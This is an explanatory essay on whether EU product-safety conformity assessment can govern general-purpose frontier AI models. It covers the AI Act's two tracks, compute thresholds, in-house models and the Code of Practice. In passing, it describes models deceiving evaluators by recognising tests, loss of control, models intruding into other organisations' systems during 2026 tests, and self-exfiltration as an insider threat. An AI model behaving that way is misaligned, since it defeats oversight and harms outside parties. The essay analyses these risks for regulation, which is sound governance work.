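# Can conformity-assessment regulation govern general-purpose frontier AI models?

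## How EU product-safety law works and where general-purpose AI models fit

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It covers AI systems, which are working software such as a program that sorts job applications, and general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of distinct tasks, whatever product a company later builds them into. The large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are general-purpose models, and people in the field call the most capable ones frontier models. The Act calls a company that develops a model or system and places it on the EU market its provider.

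The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha (2025), in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, calls the AI Act "a product safety legislation at heart". Under EU product-safety law, a maker has to show that a product meets legal requirements before it goes on sale. This procedure, which the maker carries out alone or with an outside body, is called conformity assessment. It already applies to toys, lifts and medical devices, and the Commission built its first draft of the AI Act around it in April 2021. That draft did not include general-purpose models. Legislators added them after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, but under different rules, so the Act does not apply conformity assessment to them in the full sense of the term.

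### A toy's route to the shop

A company that wants to sell a toy train for two-year-olds in the EU must meet the essential requirements of the Toy Safety Directive (Directive 2009/48/EC), which are general statements of the dangers a toy must not pose. For example, small parts must not choke a child, but the directive gives no measurements for a small part.

Those come from a harmonised standard, a technical document that a European standards body writes at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The toy standard, EN 71, describes a small test cylinder about the size of a toddler's throat. If a wheel comes off the train and fits inside the cylinder, the train fails. The company may prove safety in some other way, but if it follows the standard, authorities must presume that the toy meets the requirements the standard covers. This gives companies a strong reason to follow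 it.

Next the company puts together a technical file containing design drawings, a list of materials, a hazard analysis and test results. It keeps the file for ten years in case an authority asks for it.

The next step is the assessment itself, for which EU law has eight procedures, called modules and lettered A to H. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) traces which modules apply to which products. Under Module A, the maker checks its own work. Under Module B, a notified body examines the product type. A notified body is an organisation, usually private, that a member state has designated to assess products and that the maker pays. Module B is combined with Module C, in which the maker undertakes that every unit it makes will match the approved type. A toy maker that has applied harmonised standards throughout assesses its own product.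 Jacobs and colleagues point out that the toy directive requires this, while some other product laws merely allow it. A toy maker that has departed from the standards, or whose toy no standard covers, has to go to a notified body.

Finally, the company signs a declaration of conformity, taking legal responsibility for the claim, and puts the CE marking on the train. On a toy that went through Module A, the marking means that the manufacturer vouches for the toy, though it looks like an official seal of approval.

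Public authorities become involved once the train is on sale. In market surveillance, officials take products from shops, ports and websites and test them. They can order a company to withdraw a product even if its paperwork is correct.

Medical devices go through much the same sequence, but with more outside involvement. Manufacturers assign each device to class I, IIa, IIb or III according to its intended purpose and risks, including how invasive it is. A notified body generally has to take part for devices in the higher classes.

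### Why the EU chose this design, and what it takes for granted

The motive was trade at least as much as safety. In the early 1980s national safety rules differed, so a product that was legal in one country could be barred from sale in another. On 7 May 1985 the Council (1985), the body in which national ministers meet, adopted a resolution on a "new approach" to the problem. A British minister who attended told Parliament that the new arrangements should remove such barriers faster (Hansard, *HC Deb 22 May 1985 vol 79 c450W*, 1985). Europe had previously harmonised the technical details of products, and the ministers wanted to halt what the resolution calls "the proliferation of excessively technical separate Directives for each product".

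Under the new approach, legislators would write only the essential requirements and leave the technical detail to standards bodies. The standards would stay voluntary, but national authorities would have to presume that a product made to those standards met the requirements. Under the resolution, companies would choose how to prove conformity, and member states could not set up controls before sale unless a specific directive provided for them. Authorities would instead spot-check products already on the market.

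In 2008 the EU gathered the rules shared by its product laws into the New Legislative Framework (NLF). *European product act* (Ashton, 2026) describes its two parts. The first is a decision containing model provisions, which legislators use in each product law so that the laws are consistent. The second is a regulation on accreditation, the system by which a public body in each country vets the assessors. Since 2019 a separate regulation has covered market surveillance.

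This system works well for a toy train partly because the train in the shop in December is the same as the one the company tested in March, so a single assessment before sale can settle the matter. In its 2022 evaluation of the NLF, which Ashton summarises, the Commission found that this focus on the first sale was already awkward for goods that people repair or recycle. The difficulty is greater with AI. Jacobs and colleagues argue that a one-time inspection of a learning or opaque system is inconclusive, because its performance can degrade in use and because an assessor cannot adequately predict what a black box will do. They want assessors to audit the company's quality management too, and to keep monitoring the system in operation. All four work for Germany's accreditation body, which has an obvious interest in more assessment by accredited assessors. That interest doesn't undermine their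 argument about drift, which applies even more strongly to a model that its developer keeps retraining and connecting to new tools.

EU product-safety law also depends on a product having a known purpose. Under the 1985 resolution, products had to be safe when "used for the purposes for which they are intended". Directives could extend this test to foreseeable use where workers or consumers needed the protection. A medical device's class also depends on its intended purpose. A general-purpose model has no purpose narrow enough to classify it by. The same model can draft a letter for one customer and look for flaws in banking software for another, and the provider may not know about either use.

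The cylinder settles arguments because engineers agreed long ago on how to measure the hazard, and any laboratory that owns one will get the same result. Not every product in 1985 had such a test. Where no standard existed, or where a maker departed from the standards "in cases of innovation", the ministers required an attestation from an independent body. Novel products therefore faced more outside scrutiny before sale. The AI Act applies that principle to some AI systems but not to general-purpose models.

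### The AI Act's two tracks

High-risk AI systems follow the New Legislative Framework (NLF) route. Some are high-risk because they are products that already need an outside assessment under EU law, or safety components of such products. Others are high-risk because of how they are used, and the European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software, exam scoring and credit scoring as examples. The Act's essential requirements for these systems cover risk management, data quality, documentation, logging, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

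The European Commission's edition of *Article 43* sets out how a provider shows that its system meets them:

- For biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, a provider that has fully applied harmonised standards may choose between self-assessment and a notified body. Without standards, or with standards only partly applied, it normally has to use a notified body. This is the 1985 principle, intact.
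- For the other listed uses, including hiring, education and credit, the provider assesses itself whether or not a standard exists.
- For AI inside an already regulated product, the provider follows that product's usual procedure, with the AI requirements added.

After the assessment, the provider signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE marking, as with the toy. If it later modifies the system substantially, it has to repeat the assessment. For systems that keep learning after sale, changes that the provider specified in advance do not count as substantial modifications. This exception is a sensible adjustment to rules that assume a stable product, but it helps only a provider that can foresee how the system will change.

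Jacobs and colleagues found a gap in the third route. For some products, the original text let assessors examine the AI system without examining the company's quality management. They warned that the Commission's proposed amendment would let assessors examine quality management without examining the AI system. The version that Parliament and Council adopted in July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), requires assessors to examine both.

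General-purpose models are on the other track. Articles 51 to 56 of the Act require no certificate, notified body or CE marking for them. What they impose is a set of continuing duties. According to the European Commission's edition of *Article 53*, every provider of a general-purpose model has to:

- keep up-to-date technical documentation, including test results, and hand it over on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
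- tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do;
- have a policy for complying with copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training content.

Developers of freely licensed open models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model is a systemic-risk model, the Act's category for the most capable general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model is in this category once its training has taken more than 10^25 computing operations.

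*Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024) places further duties on providers of systemic-risk models. They must evaluate the model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", which includes deliberately attacking it to find weaknesses, and they must assess and mitigate systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and intrusion. The risks they must assess include those that stem from the model's development, as well as from its sale or use, whereas toy law does not make a company answerable to the market surveillance authority for what happens in its workshop.

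Until a harmonised standard exists, a provider can show that it complies with these duties by relying on a code of practice, such as the one the Commission published in 2025. A harmonised standard would bring the familiar presumption of conformity, but a code brings none and has only "limited legal effect", according to a recital to the European Union's 2026 amendment. A provider that uses neither must show the Commission an adequate alternative means of compliance. Under the 1985 design, the maker of an unprecedented product had to go to an independent assessor before sale, whereas under the AI Act the developer of an unprecedented model goes to its future supervisor, which does not have to approve anything before release.

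National authorities enforce most of the rules on AI systems, but the Commission alone enforces those on general-purpose models, as Marcelin (2026) notes in *Enforcement of the AI Act*. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

The two tracks meet when a company builds a system on top of a general-purpose model. A diagnostic device built this way may well need assessment by a notified body, and the amended Act gives notified bodies a category for systems of this kind. If the same corporate group makes both the model and the system, and the AI Office supervises the system, the Commission itself is responsible for any third-party assessment the system needs before sale. In both cases the assessment is of the system, and the underlying model gets no certificate of its own.

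Calling the model duties "conformity assessment" is therefore only partly right. Both the model rules and the NLF set broad requirements in law, leave technical detail to documents that industry helps to write, require a file that the authority can demand, attach duties to the moment when a product first reaches the market, and let a public authority step in afterwards. But the model rules lack the central step of conformity assessment. Before a toy or a high-risk AI system may lawfully go on sale, someone must conclude that it conforms and sign a declaration saying so. A provider of a frontier model must also comply from the day of release, but it can release the model without a comparable declaration.

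### The GDPR as the other model

In that respect the model duties look more like privacy law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018 to nearly every organisation that handles personal data in the EU. A company doesn't need a certificate before it starts, but under the GDPR's accountability principle it must comply and be able to demonstrate that it does. It must keep records of what it does with people's data. Before doing anything likely to put people at high risk, it must also write an impact assessment that describes the risk and the measures against it. If a high risk remains that the company cannot reduce, it must consult the data protection authority before going ahead. Otherwise the authority may never see the assessment.

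GDPR enforcement comes later. Companies must report many kinds of data breach within 72 hours, individuals can complain, and authorities can investigate on their own initiative and impose fines of up to 4 per cent of worldwide turnover or 20 million euros, whichever is higher. The main institutional difference from the AI Act's model rules is that national authorities enforce the GDPR. They must cooperate on cross-border cases through what Marcelin describes as a "one-stop shop" mechanism.

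An official who doubts the safety of a toy train can buy one and put its wheels in the cylinder. But to check a company's impact assessment under the GDPR, or a developer's evaluation of an AI model, the official needs things that only the company has, such as internal logs, test records and unreleased versions. What the regulator finds out under the GDPR or the AI Act therefore depends heavily on what the company looked for and wrote down.

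### What the rules would have to detect

Three kinds of danger matter most in the debate over frontier models. *Dangerous capabilities* are abilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, that could cause large-scale harm if someone misuses or misdirects them. *Deceptive behaviour* means misleading a model's developers or evaluators, including by behaving differently when the model recognises a test. *Loss of control* means that an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily correct or stop it.

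*Present harms*, by contrast, are harms that AI systems in everyday use already cause people, such as when a hiring tool marks down applicants of one sex or an app turns a classmate's photograph into a fake nude. EU law targets some of these directly. From 2 December 2026, for example, the 2026 amendment bans AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

Article 55 refers to systemic risk and does not name any of the three frontier dangers. The annotated text of *Article 55* defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must also have a significant effect on the EU market, through the model's reach or through "actual or reasonably foreseeable" damage to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. This definition is broad enough to cover both present harms and the frontier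 dangers, so its effect depends heavily on which risks providers and the AI Office choose to look for.

The dangers of frontier models challenge product law in different ways. A dangerous capability is the most like an ordinary hazard, because it is a property of the product and a good enough test could in principle reveal it. Deceptive behaviour undermines the test itself. Product regulators faced something similar with Volkswagen diesel cars, whose software recognised emissions tests and reduced emissions only while they lasted. But engineers had written that software, so investigators could look for the people responsible and the code they wrote, whereas a model may learn to deceive during training without anyone intending it. Loss of control is an event rather than a property of the product, and it could happen inside the developer's offices before the model reaches the market.

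### The timetable

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | The first prohibitions apply |
| 2 August 2025 | The duties for general-purpose models apply |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce the model duties, with fines |
| 2 December 2027 | The rules for listed high-risk uses apply (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | The rules for high-risk AI in regulated products apply (originally 2 August 2027) |

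Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 introduced the two postponements. It came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the original deadlines. Its recitals attribute the postponements to delays in the standards, the national authorities and the arrangements for conformity assessment. Marcelin's figures support the point about the authorities. Member states had until August 2025 to name a single point of contact for the Act, but by March 2026 the Commission's list had entries for only eight of the 27.

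The postponement also enlarges an exemption. If a provider lawfully sells even one unit of a high-risk system before the new date, it can keep selling that type without meeting the new requirements as long as the design stays the same. Systems meant for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. This is an ordinary transitional rule for products like lifts and toys, but it gives software providers a reason to ship early and to describe later changes as minor.

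As of December 2026, the Act's track with real conformity assessment does not yet bind any provider. The other track has been in force for sixteen months and enforceable for four. There is therefore no record yet of AI systems passing or failing the Act's own procedure. Evidence on how such procedures perform has to come from older products, and evidence on companies that assess themselves and are checked by a regulator later has to come from the GDPR.

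## Which models are covered, and from what moment

The duties for systemic-risk models bind a company only if its model is capable enough and the company has placed it on the EU market. The capability condition is largely a matter of arithmetic, but the market condition is harder to apply because lawyers disagree about whether it covers models that AI companies use in-house, which are often their most capable.

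### How the Act measures capability

A systemic-risk model must first be a general-purpose model. The Act defines these by their "significant generality" and the range of tasks they can do, which gives a developer nothing to measure. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts if its training took more than 10^23 computing operations and it can generate language, or can turn text into images or video. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, even if its training exceeded that threshold. A model that doesn't meet the criterion can still count if it is exceptionally versatile. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

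Under Article 51, a general-purpose model becomes a systemic-risk model if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The threshold of 10^25 operations only creates a presumption that a model has such capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria it should consider. WilmerHale's *Navigating Generative AI Under the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) summarises these criteria, which include the model's size, its training data and computing, the kinds of input and output it handles, its benchmark results and its reach in the EU market.

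To see how the presumption works, suppose a company trains two models on 15 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. A standard approximation, which the Commission accepts for many large language models, gives the number of operations as

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

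| Parameters (N) | Tokens (D) | Operations (C) | Presumed to be a systemic-risk model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 billion | 15 trillion | 1.8 × 10^25 | Yes |
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | No |

The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30 per cent, and an error of that size would still leave the smaller model below the threshold. The model would cross the threshold if the company trained it on about 24 trillion tokens instead. The formula assumes that every parameter is used to process every token. If only some parameters are used for each token, the company counts the operations that the model actually performs.

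A company can also estimate training compute from chip time. The larger model needs roughly ten million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips at half their peak speed, or about six weeks on 10,000 of them. Companies reserve that much capacity well in advance, so they know before training starts whether a model will exceed the threshold. The European Commission therefore expects them to make the estimate before the main training run and to notify it within two weeks of learning that the model will exceed the threshold. This means a company may have to report a model before it exists, which toy makers do not have to do for their products.

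In its notification, a provider can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. It has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It cannot rely on safeguards, because in the Commission's view a model made safe only by its mitigations still poses systemic risks, which the provider has to keep managing. A more promising argument is that the model is no longer near the frontier. The model is compared with the most advanced models at the time, so one trained with just over 10^25 operations might easily have counted among them in 2023 but fallen far behind by 2026.

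### What a count of operations misses

The Commission concedes that computing is an imperfect proxy for capability. A provider has good reason to object if the threshold wrongly covers its model, but if the threshold misses a model that should be covered, the Commission has to notice and designate it. The provider's duties then start only when the Commission informs it of the designation. If the developer has already released the model for public download, copies may have spread worldwide by then.

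A developer can get a capable model below the line by distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a large one. Under the guidelines, the small model's total excludes the computing that trained the large model but includes the computing used to generate the output, unless the resulting data is public. Suppose the 200-billion-parameter model generated a tenth of the smaller model's training text. That would add about 6 × 10^23 operations, for a total of 6.9 × 10^24, which is still below the line even though the larger model is well above it.

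A model can also be too specialised for the Act to cover but still be dangerous. ESM3, a protein-design model made by EvolutionaryScale, takes part of a protein's sequence, structure or function from a user and fills in the rest. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) compared its abilities with the seven steps an attacker would have to complete in a biological attack. They judged that the model could make four of those steps easier, including design and weaponisation. They ran no experiment, and they acknowledge that other researchers doubt that today's biological tools add much to the real-world risk.

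Their legal finding, that ESM3 seems to fall outside the systemic-risk category, is firmer. Only a general-purpose model can be a systemic-risk model, and ESM3 fails the Commission's rule of thumb for general-purpose models because it does not work in human language. The guidelines also give models of "physical systems" as an example of what is out of scope. However, Annex XIII mentions biological sequences as a type of input and output to consider.

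Qureshi and colleagues may even understate the gap. They report that the smallest version, which anyone can download, took 1.07 × 10^24 operations to train, well above the 10^23 threshold. But their own figures of 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion tokens imply a total of only about 6.5 × 10^21. The higher total probably belongs to the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters and is available only through the company's filtered service. If so, the downloadable version meets neither the computing criterion nor the language one.

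The quickest remedy Qureshi and colleagues propose is for the Commission to read "general-purpose" broadly and designate ESM3. The guidelines could allow this under their exception for versatile models that miss the usual criterion, but it is unclear whether designing a protein, predicting its shape and identifying its function are a "wide range of distinct tasks". A biologist might well think so, but the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages before its articles, support both readings. Recital 98 treats models with at least a billion parameters and large-scale training as general, while Recital 99 gives models that generate text, audio, images or video as the typical case. Qureshi and colleagues also suggest revising the guidelines, amending the Act so that the Commission could designate specialised models directly, and adding biological models to the EU's export controls.

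The rule for modified models uses the same proxy. A company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes the provider of the new version only if it uses more than a third of the computing that trained the original. For the 200-billion-parameter model, that is 6 × 10^24 operations. The European Commission reasons that the original provider could not have foreseen how such a large change would affect the risks, which implies that it should foresee the effects of smaller changes. Yet removing a model's trained refusal to help with weapons takes a tiny fraction of that computing, so someone who does this to a downloadable model would normally take on none of a provider's duties.

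### When a model reaches the market

Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time, as part of a commercial activity but not necessarily for money. Offering it through a chatbot, a programming interface or a free download counts. A developer outside the EU can become a provider when another company brings a product containing the developer's model into the EU. If the developer has clearly ruled out use there, the other company becomes the provider instead. Providers of models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

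The duties for a model that will be released begin before its release date. The European Commission considers a model's life to begin with its main training run, and expects the provider to assess and reduce systemic risks from then on.

The dispute is about internal deployment, where a company uses a model that it has not released and may never release. Staff may use such a model to write code, review security or help build the next model. Internal deployment can last months even for models that are later released, as with GPT-4, which OpenAI used internally for six months before releasing it in 2023. The notification rule does not settle whether the Act applies to internal deployment, because the rule binds providers, and a company becomes a model's provider by placing it on the market.

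### The argument over in-house models

Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, sets out the fullest case for coverage. Matteo Pistillo works at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. The argument starts with AI systems, meaning models combined with the software and tools that let them do things, and finds four routes into the Act:

- **Own use.** The Act covers providers that put AI systems into service, and its definition of this includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union". Giving a coding agent to staff in a Paris office would qualify.
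- **Business use.** The Commission's general guide to product law defines commercial activity as supplying goods in a business-related context. On a broad reading, a company could place a system on the market by using it in its own business. Pistillo admits that this stretches the ordinary meaning of the phrase.
- **Users in the EU.** The Act covers deployers located in the EU, and a deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority. It does not exclude a company that uses a system it built itself.
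- **Output in the EU.** The Act also covers companies elsewhere if people in the EU use what their systems produce. An agent in California might run experiments whose results go to colleagues in Europe.

These routes lead to the rules for systems, so Pistillo relies on Recital 97 to reach the duties for models. Under that recital, a provider that builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service has also placed the model on the market. A model is of little use to its developer without tools and access to data, so almost every serious internal deployment involves a system. Pistillo adds that otherwise the Act could cover an in-house system built on a narrow model but not one built on the company's most powerful model, which would be perverse.

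However, the binding text treats systems and models differently. Article 2 applies the Act to providers who place AI systems on the market *or put them into service*, but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing on the market. Legislators could have used the same words for both if they had wanted to cover models that never leave the company. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models still in research, development or prototyping before release. Weil's *Are you a GPAI model provider*, a law firm's guide for clients, concludes that purely internal models are generally outside the Act, provided they are not essential to a product or service and do not affect individuals' rights.

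Both conditions come from Recital 97. In the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the recital first exempts "purely internal processes" that meet those conditions. The next sentence states that systemic-risk models "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". Supporters of coverage can read "always" as removing the exemption for these models. A company could answer that the sentence only confirms the heavier duties for models already on the market, because which obligations are "relevant" depends on whether the Act applies at all.

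A recital can help a court interpret an article but cannot override it. Pistillo relies on this principle to dismiss Recital 109, which seems to give research a broader exemption than the articles do. The same principle weakens the argument from Recital 97 if a court finds that Article 2 is clear.

The Commission's July 2025 guidelines take a middle position. Their list of ways to place a model on the market includes using it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. The entry leaves the meaning of "essential" open. A model that answers staff questions about holiday leave is surely not essential to the company's chatbot, but one that writes much of the chatbot's code or generates its training data may well be. The entry also doesn't specify whether systemic-risk models are covered even when their internal use meets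 neither condition. As of early December 2026, the guidelines remain the Commission's published position on internal use. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies not to assume that models they keep in-house are beyond the Act.

### Which research is exempt

Even if the Act covers internal deployment in general, a company could claim that its model is for research. Article 2(6) exempts models and systems developed and used "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Pistillo considers this exemption narrow. A model used both to help with research and to draft contracts has more than one purpose, and Recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from product-oriented research, which loses its exemption once the system is in service.

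To distinguish scientific research from product research, Pistillo uses REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. Under REACH, scientific research happens in controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product research includes improving a production process in a pilot plant or at full scale. By analogy, training a small model with a deliberate flaw to study that flaw would be scientific research, and using a model to speed up the training of the company's next model would be product research.

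The analogy is useful but open to challenge. Scale is a doubtful test of what counts as science, because some scientific projects, such as the Large Hadron Collider, are enormous. Purpose is also a difficult test, because a method discovered in basic research can end up in a product a year later. And the GDPR's recitals count technological development and privately funded research as scientific. Pistillo acknowledges all three problems. A company could also argue that courts should read the same phrase consistently across EU laws.

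Article 2(8) is a stronger defence for a company whose model causes harm during a test. It exempts research, testing and development activity *on* a model before the company places it on the market or puts it into service. Pistillo argues that this protection ends when staff start using the model for real work, since the system is then in service. A company would reply that, for models, only placement on the market ends the exemption. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that, after models from OpenAI and Anthropic got into other organisations' systems during tests in 2026, lawyers argued that the research exemption put such testing outside the Act.

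The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. A model that breaks out of a simulation is outside the laboratory, but nobody planned to test it there.

Article 2(8) must also be read consistently with Article 55. If Article 2(8) exempted everything before release, the Article 55 duty to assess risks from development would cover little, which favours the Commission's view that the duties extend back to the training run. This argument applies only to models that companies eventually release, because Article 55 binds providers, and the developer of a model that never reaches the market may not be a provider.

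A court would therefore have to decide whether a company places a model on the market when it supplies the model to its own staff. It would also have to decide when a model stops being the object of research and becomes a tool for product development, and what connects a model in an American data centre to the EU. The companies have the better argument when a model stays entirely in-house and outside Europe. The case for coverage is much stronger if staff in the EU use the model, or if a product on sale there depends on it.

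### A toy in the workshop

Product law starts at the point of sale because that is when the public normally encounters the product. A badly made toy train may injure someone on the factory floor, but workplace safety law covers that. The train cannot choke a child until someone takes it out of the factory.

A model can affect outsiders as soon as its developer gives it tools and a network connection, or during a test of whether it is dangerous. According to the OpenAI report that Andrš quotes, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. On the narrow reading of the Act, a company could run such a model for years without having to give the AI Office a risk assessment, and the Office might not know that the model existed.

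EU product law also addresses harm that can occur before sale. A company that wants to try an unapproved implant on patients must follow rules on clinical investigations, because the trial itself can injure people. REACH applies to manufacturing chemicals as well as selling them. The point of sale is a convenient starting point for regulating goods that stay unused until someone buys them, but EU legislators have chosen an earlier one where the hazard required it.

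### Starting the duties earlier

Legislators could do the same for systemic-risk models by starting the duties at the main training run, or when staff first use the model in their work. As Pistillo notes, California's Senate Bill 53 already requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from the *internal use* of their frontier models. In the EU, the change would be smaller than it sounds, because companies planning to release a systemic-risk model already have to notify the Commission around the start of training, and the Commission already treats the model's life as beginning then. An amendment would extend this to models that companies do not intend to release.

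One objection is that the change would burden research. A training run is partly an experiment, and developers abandon some models before anyone uses them. A company also can't fully evaluate a model that is still in training. But the duties could be phased in, so that a company must securely contain and monitor the model from the start but need not fully evaluate it until just before staff rely on it. Few companies can afford a run of 10^25 operations, so the change would hardly affect university laboratories.

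The objection about jurisdiction is harder to answer. EU legislators adopted the Act mainly under their power to regulate the internal market. If a company trains a model in Texas, uses it only there and sells nothing in Europe, its link to that market is weak, and the AI Office would struggle to inspect it or collect a fine. Legislators could limit the earlier duties to companies that already sell a model in the EU. That would cover the leading American developers, but it would give a company building powerful models only for its own use a reason to stay out of Europe.

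Regulating a model from its first internal use would disrupt research less than regulating it from the start of its main training run. But it would invite disputes about whether a test counts as use, and models in test environments caused the 2026 incidents. Starting at the main training run avoids those disputes, because a developer knows when the run begins and roughly how much computing it will take.

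## Who sets the requirements: technical standards and the Code of Practice

Article 55 requires the provider of a systemic-risk model to assess and mitigate the model's risks. It does not specify how many tests an assessment needs or how much risk may remain afterwards, so an inspector cannot check compliance from the article alone. Toy law is just as vague, but becomes checkable through the standard that describes the test cylinder. A European committee is still writing such standards for high-risk AI systems. General-purpose models have a voluntary code instead, and it lets each company set the most important limit, the level of danger at which the company must hold a model back.

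### The committee and its late standards

The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations that work through national standards bodies, to develop AI standards. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts the text. The committee has more than 300 experts from over 20 countries, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). The national bodies run a public consultation on each draft and normally hold a formal vote before publication. Companies that follow a published standard gain the presumption of conformity only after the Commission has reviewed the standard against the Act and its reference has appeared in the EU's Official Journal.

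The committee's makeup is disputed. *Bias baked in* (2025), a report by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, describes the standards bodies as "heavily skewed towards the tech industry". Kroet (2025), in *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*, gives the group's count, in which 54 of 143 members represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, or 55 per cent together. In response, the European Commission cited the committee's own questionnaire in February 2026, in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The counts may differ partly because the campaigners grouped consultants with industry, while some consultants may have described themselves as independent. Outsiders can't check this because the membership list omits professional affiliations and the Commission holds no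 official statistics.

The Commission also defended industry's large role, saying that the work needs technical specialists and that companies are the main users of standards. That argument is good for technical questions such as the width of a cylinder, but weaker for JTC 21, which also has to write standards on bias. Engineering expertise does not settle how much unequal treatment is too much. Consumer groups and trade unions do take part, and an association of small businesses leads the working group on risk management and quality management.

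Corporate Europe Observatory took its complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. In a November 2026 decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, the Ombudsman found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them, but encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness. Harmonised standards form part of EU law, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that the public has an overriding interest in seeing the finished texts. The Commission maintains that this interest does not extend to drafts and minutes.

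The standards are also late. The Council of the EU's slides, *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), give the original deadline as April 2025. The Commission later moved it to August 2026, when the high-risk rules were due to apply. The slides attribute the delay to technical complexity, the time it takes to reach consensus, and an influx of experts who had never drafted a standard. The Commission considered ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard on AI management, as a shortcut but rejected it because it rests on a different understanding of risk.

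CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced an "exceptional and temporary measure" that lets the committee skip the formal vote and leave comments for the next edition if a draft does well in the consultation. This saves time, but a first edition may contain faults that someone has already pointed out.

The first standard, EN 18286, came out in July 2026. It covers quality management, meaning how a provider governs and documents its work (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). Standards on risk management and cybersecurity, among others, are meant to follow. The delay in producing the standards was one of the reasons the European Parliament and Council gave for postponing the high-risk rules. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, complains that the postponement only gave Brussels more time. Lack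 of time was at least part of the problem with the standards, but more time won't settle the committee's question of how much human oversight is enough.

None of this work covers general-purpose models. The Commission's request to CEN and CENELEC concerns high-risk systems only.

### What a signatory of the Code has to do

For the most capable models, the nearest thing to a standard is the chapter on safety and security in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). This chapter sets out ten commitments. The Commission appointed Samwald, Bengio and colleagues as independent experts to lead the drafting, which took nine months according to their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Two other chapters, on transparency and copyright, apply to providers of general-purpose models of any size.

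A signatory starts by writing a *framework*, a standing policy for managing the risks of its models. The framework describes the levels of risk the company recognises, the safeguards each level requires and who is responsible for what. In it, the company also estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level its models have reached so far. The company has to settle the framework at least two weeks before release, show it to the AI Office unredacted and review it at least once a year. During development, the company also runs quick tests at trigger points it has chosen in advance, such as after a certain amount of training.

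For each model, the company then identifies the risks. It draws up its own list under five headings: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Whatever else it finds, it must assess four specified risks, a selection that critics dispute:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model makes an attack or accident with such materials easier or more destructive.
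- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables sophisticated cyber-attacks on a large scale.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of powerful decision-makers.

The company then analyzes the risk. It collects outside evidence such as incident records and forecasts, tests the model (normally alongside independent evaluators), and works out how the harm could come about. Finally, it estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a range of probabilities and a range of damage in euros, but a single word such as "moderate" also satisfies the Code.

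The company compares that estimate with its own acceptance criteria. If the risk is too high, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment, and it may not release the model until the risk is acceptable. Safeguards might include training the model to refuse certain requests or giving full access only to vetted users. The company must also protect the model from theft. The Code describes one kind of attacker as a group comparable to ten experienced professionals, with several months and up to one million euros to spend. The company must also guard against insider threats, which the Code defines to include an AI model that copies itself out of the company's systems. A model weaker than one that anybody can download needs no such protection.

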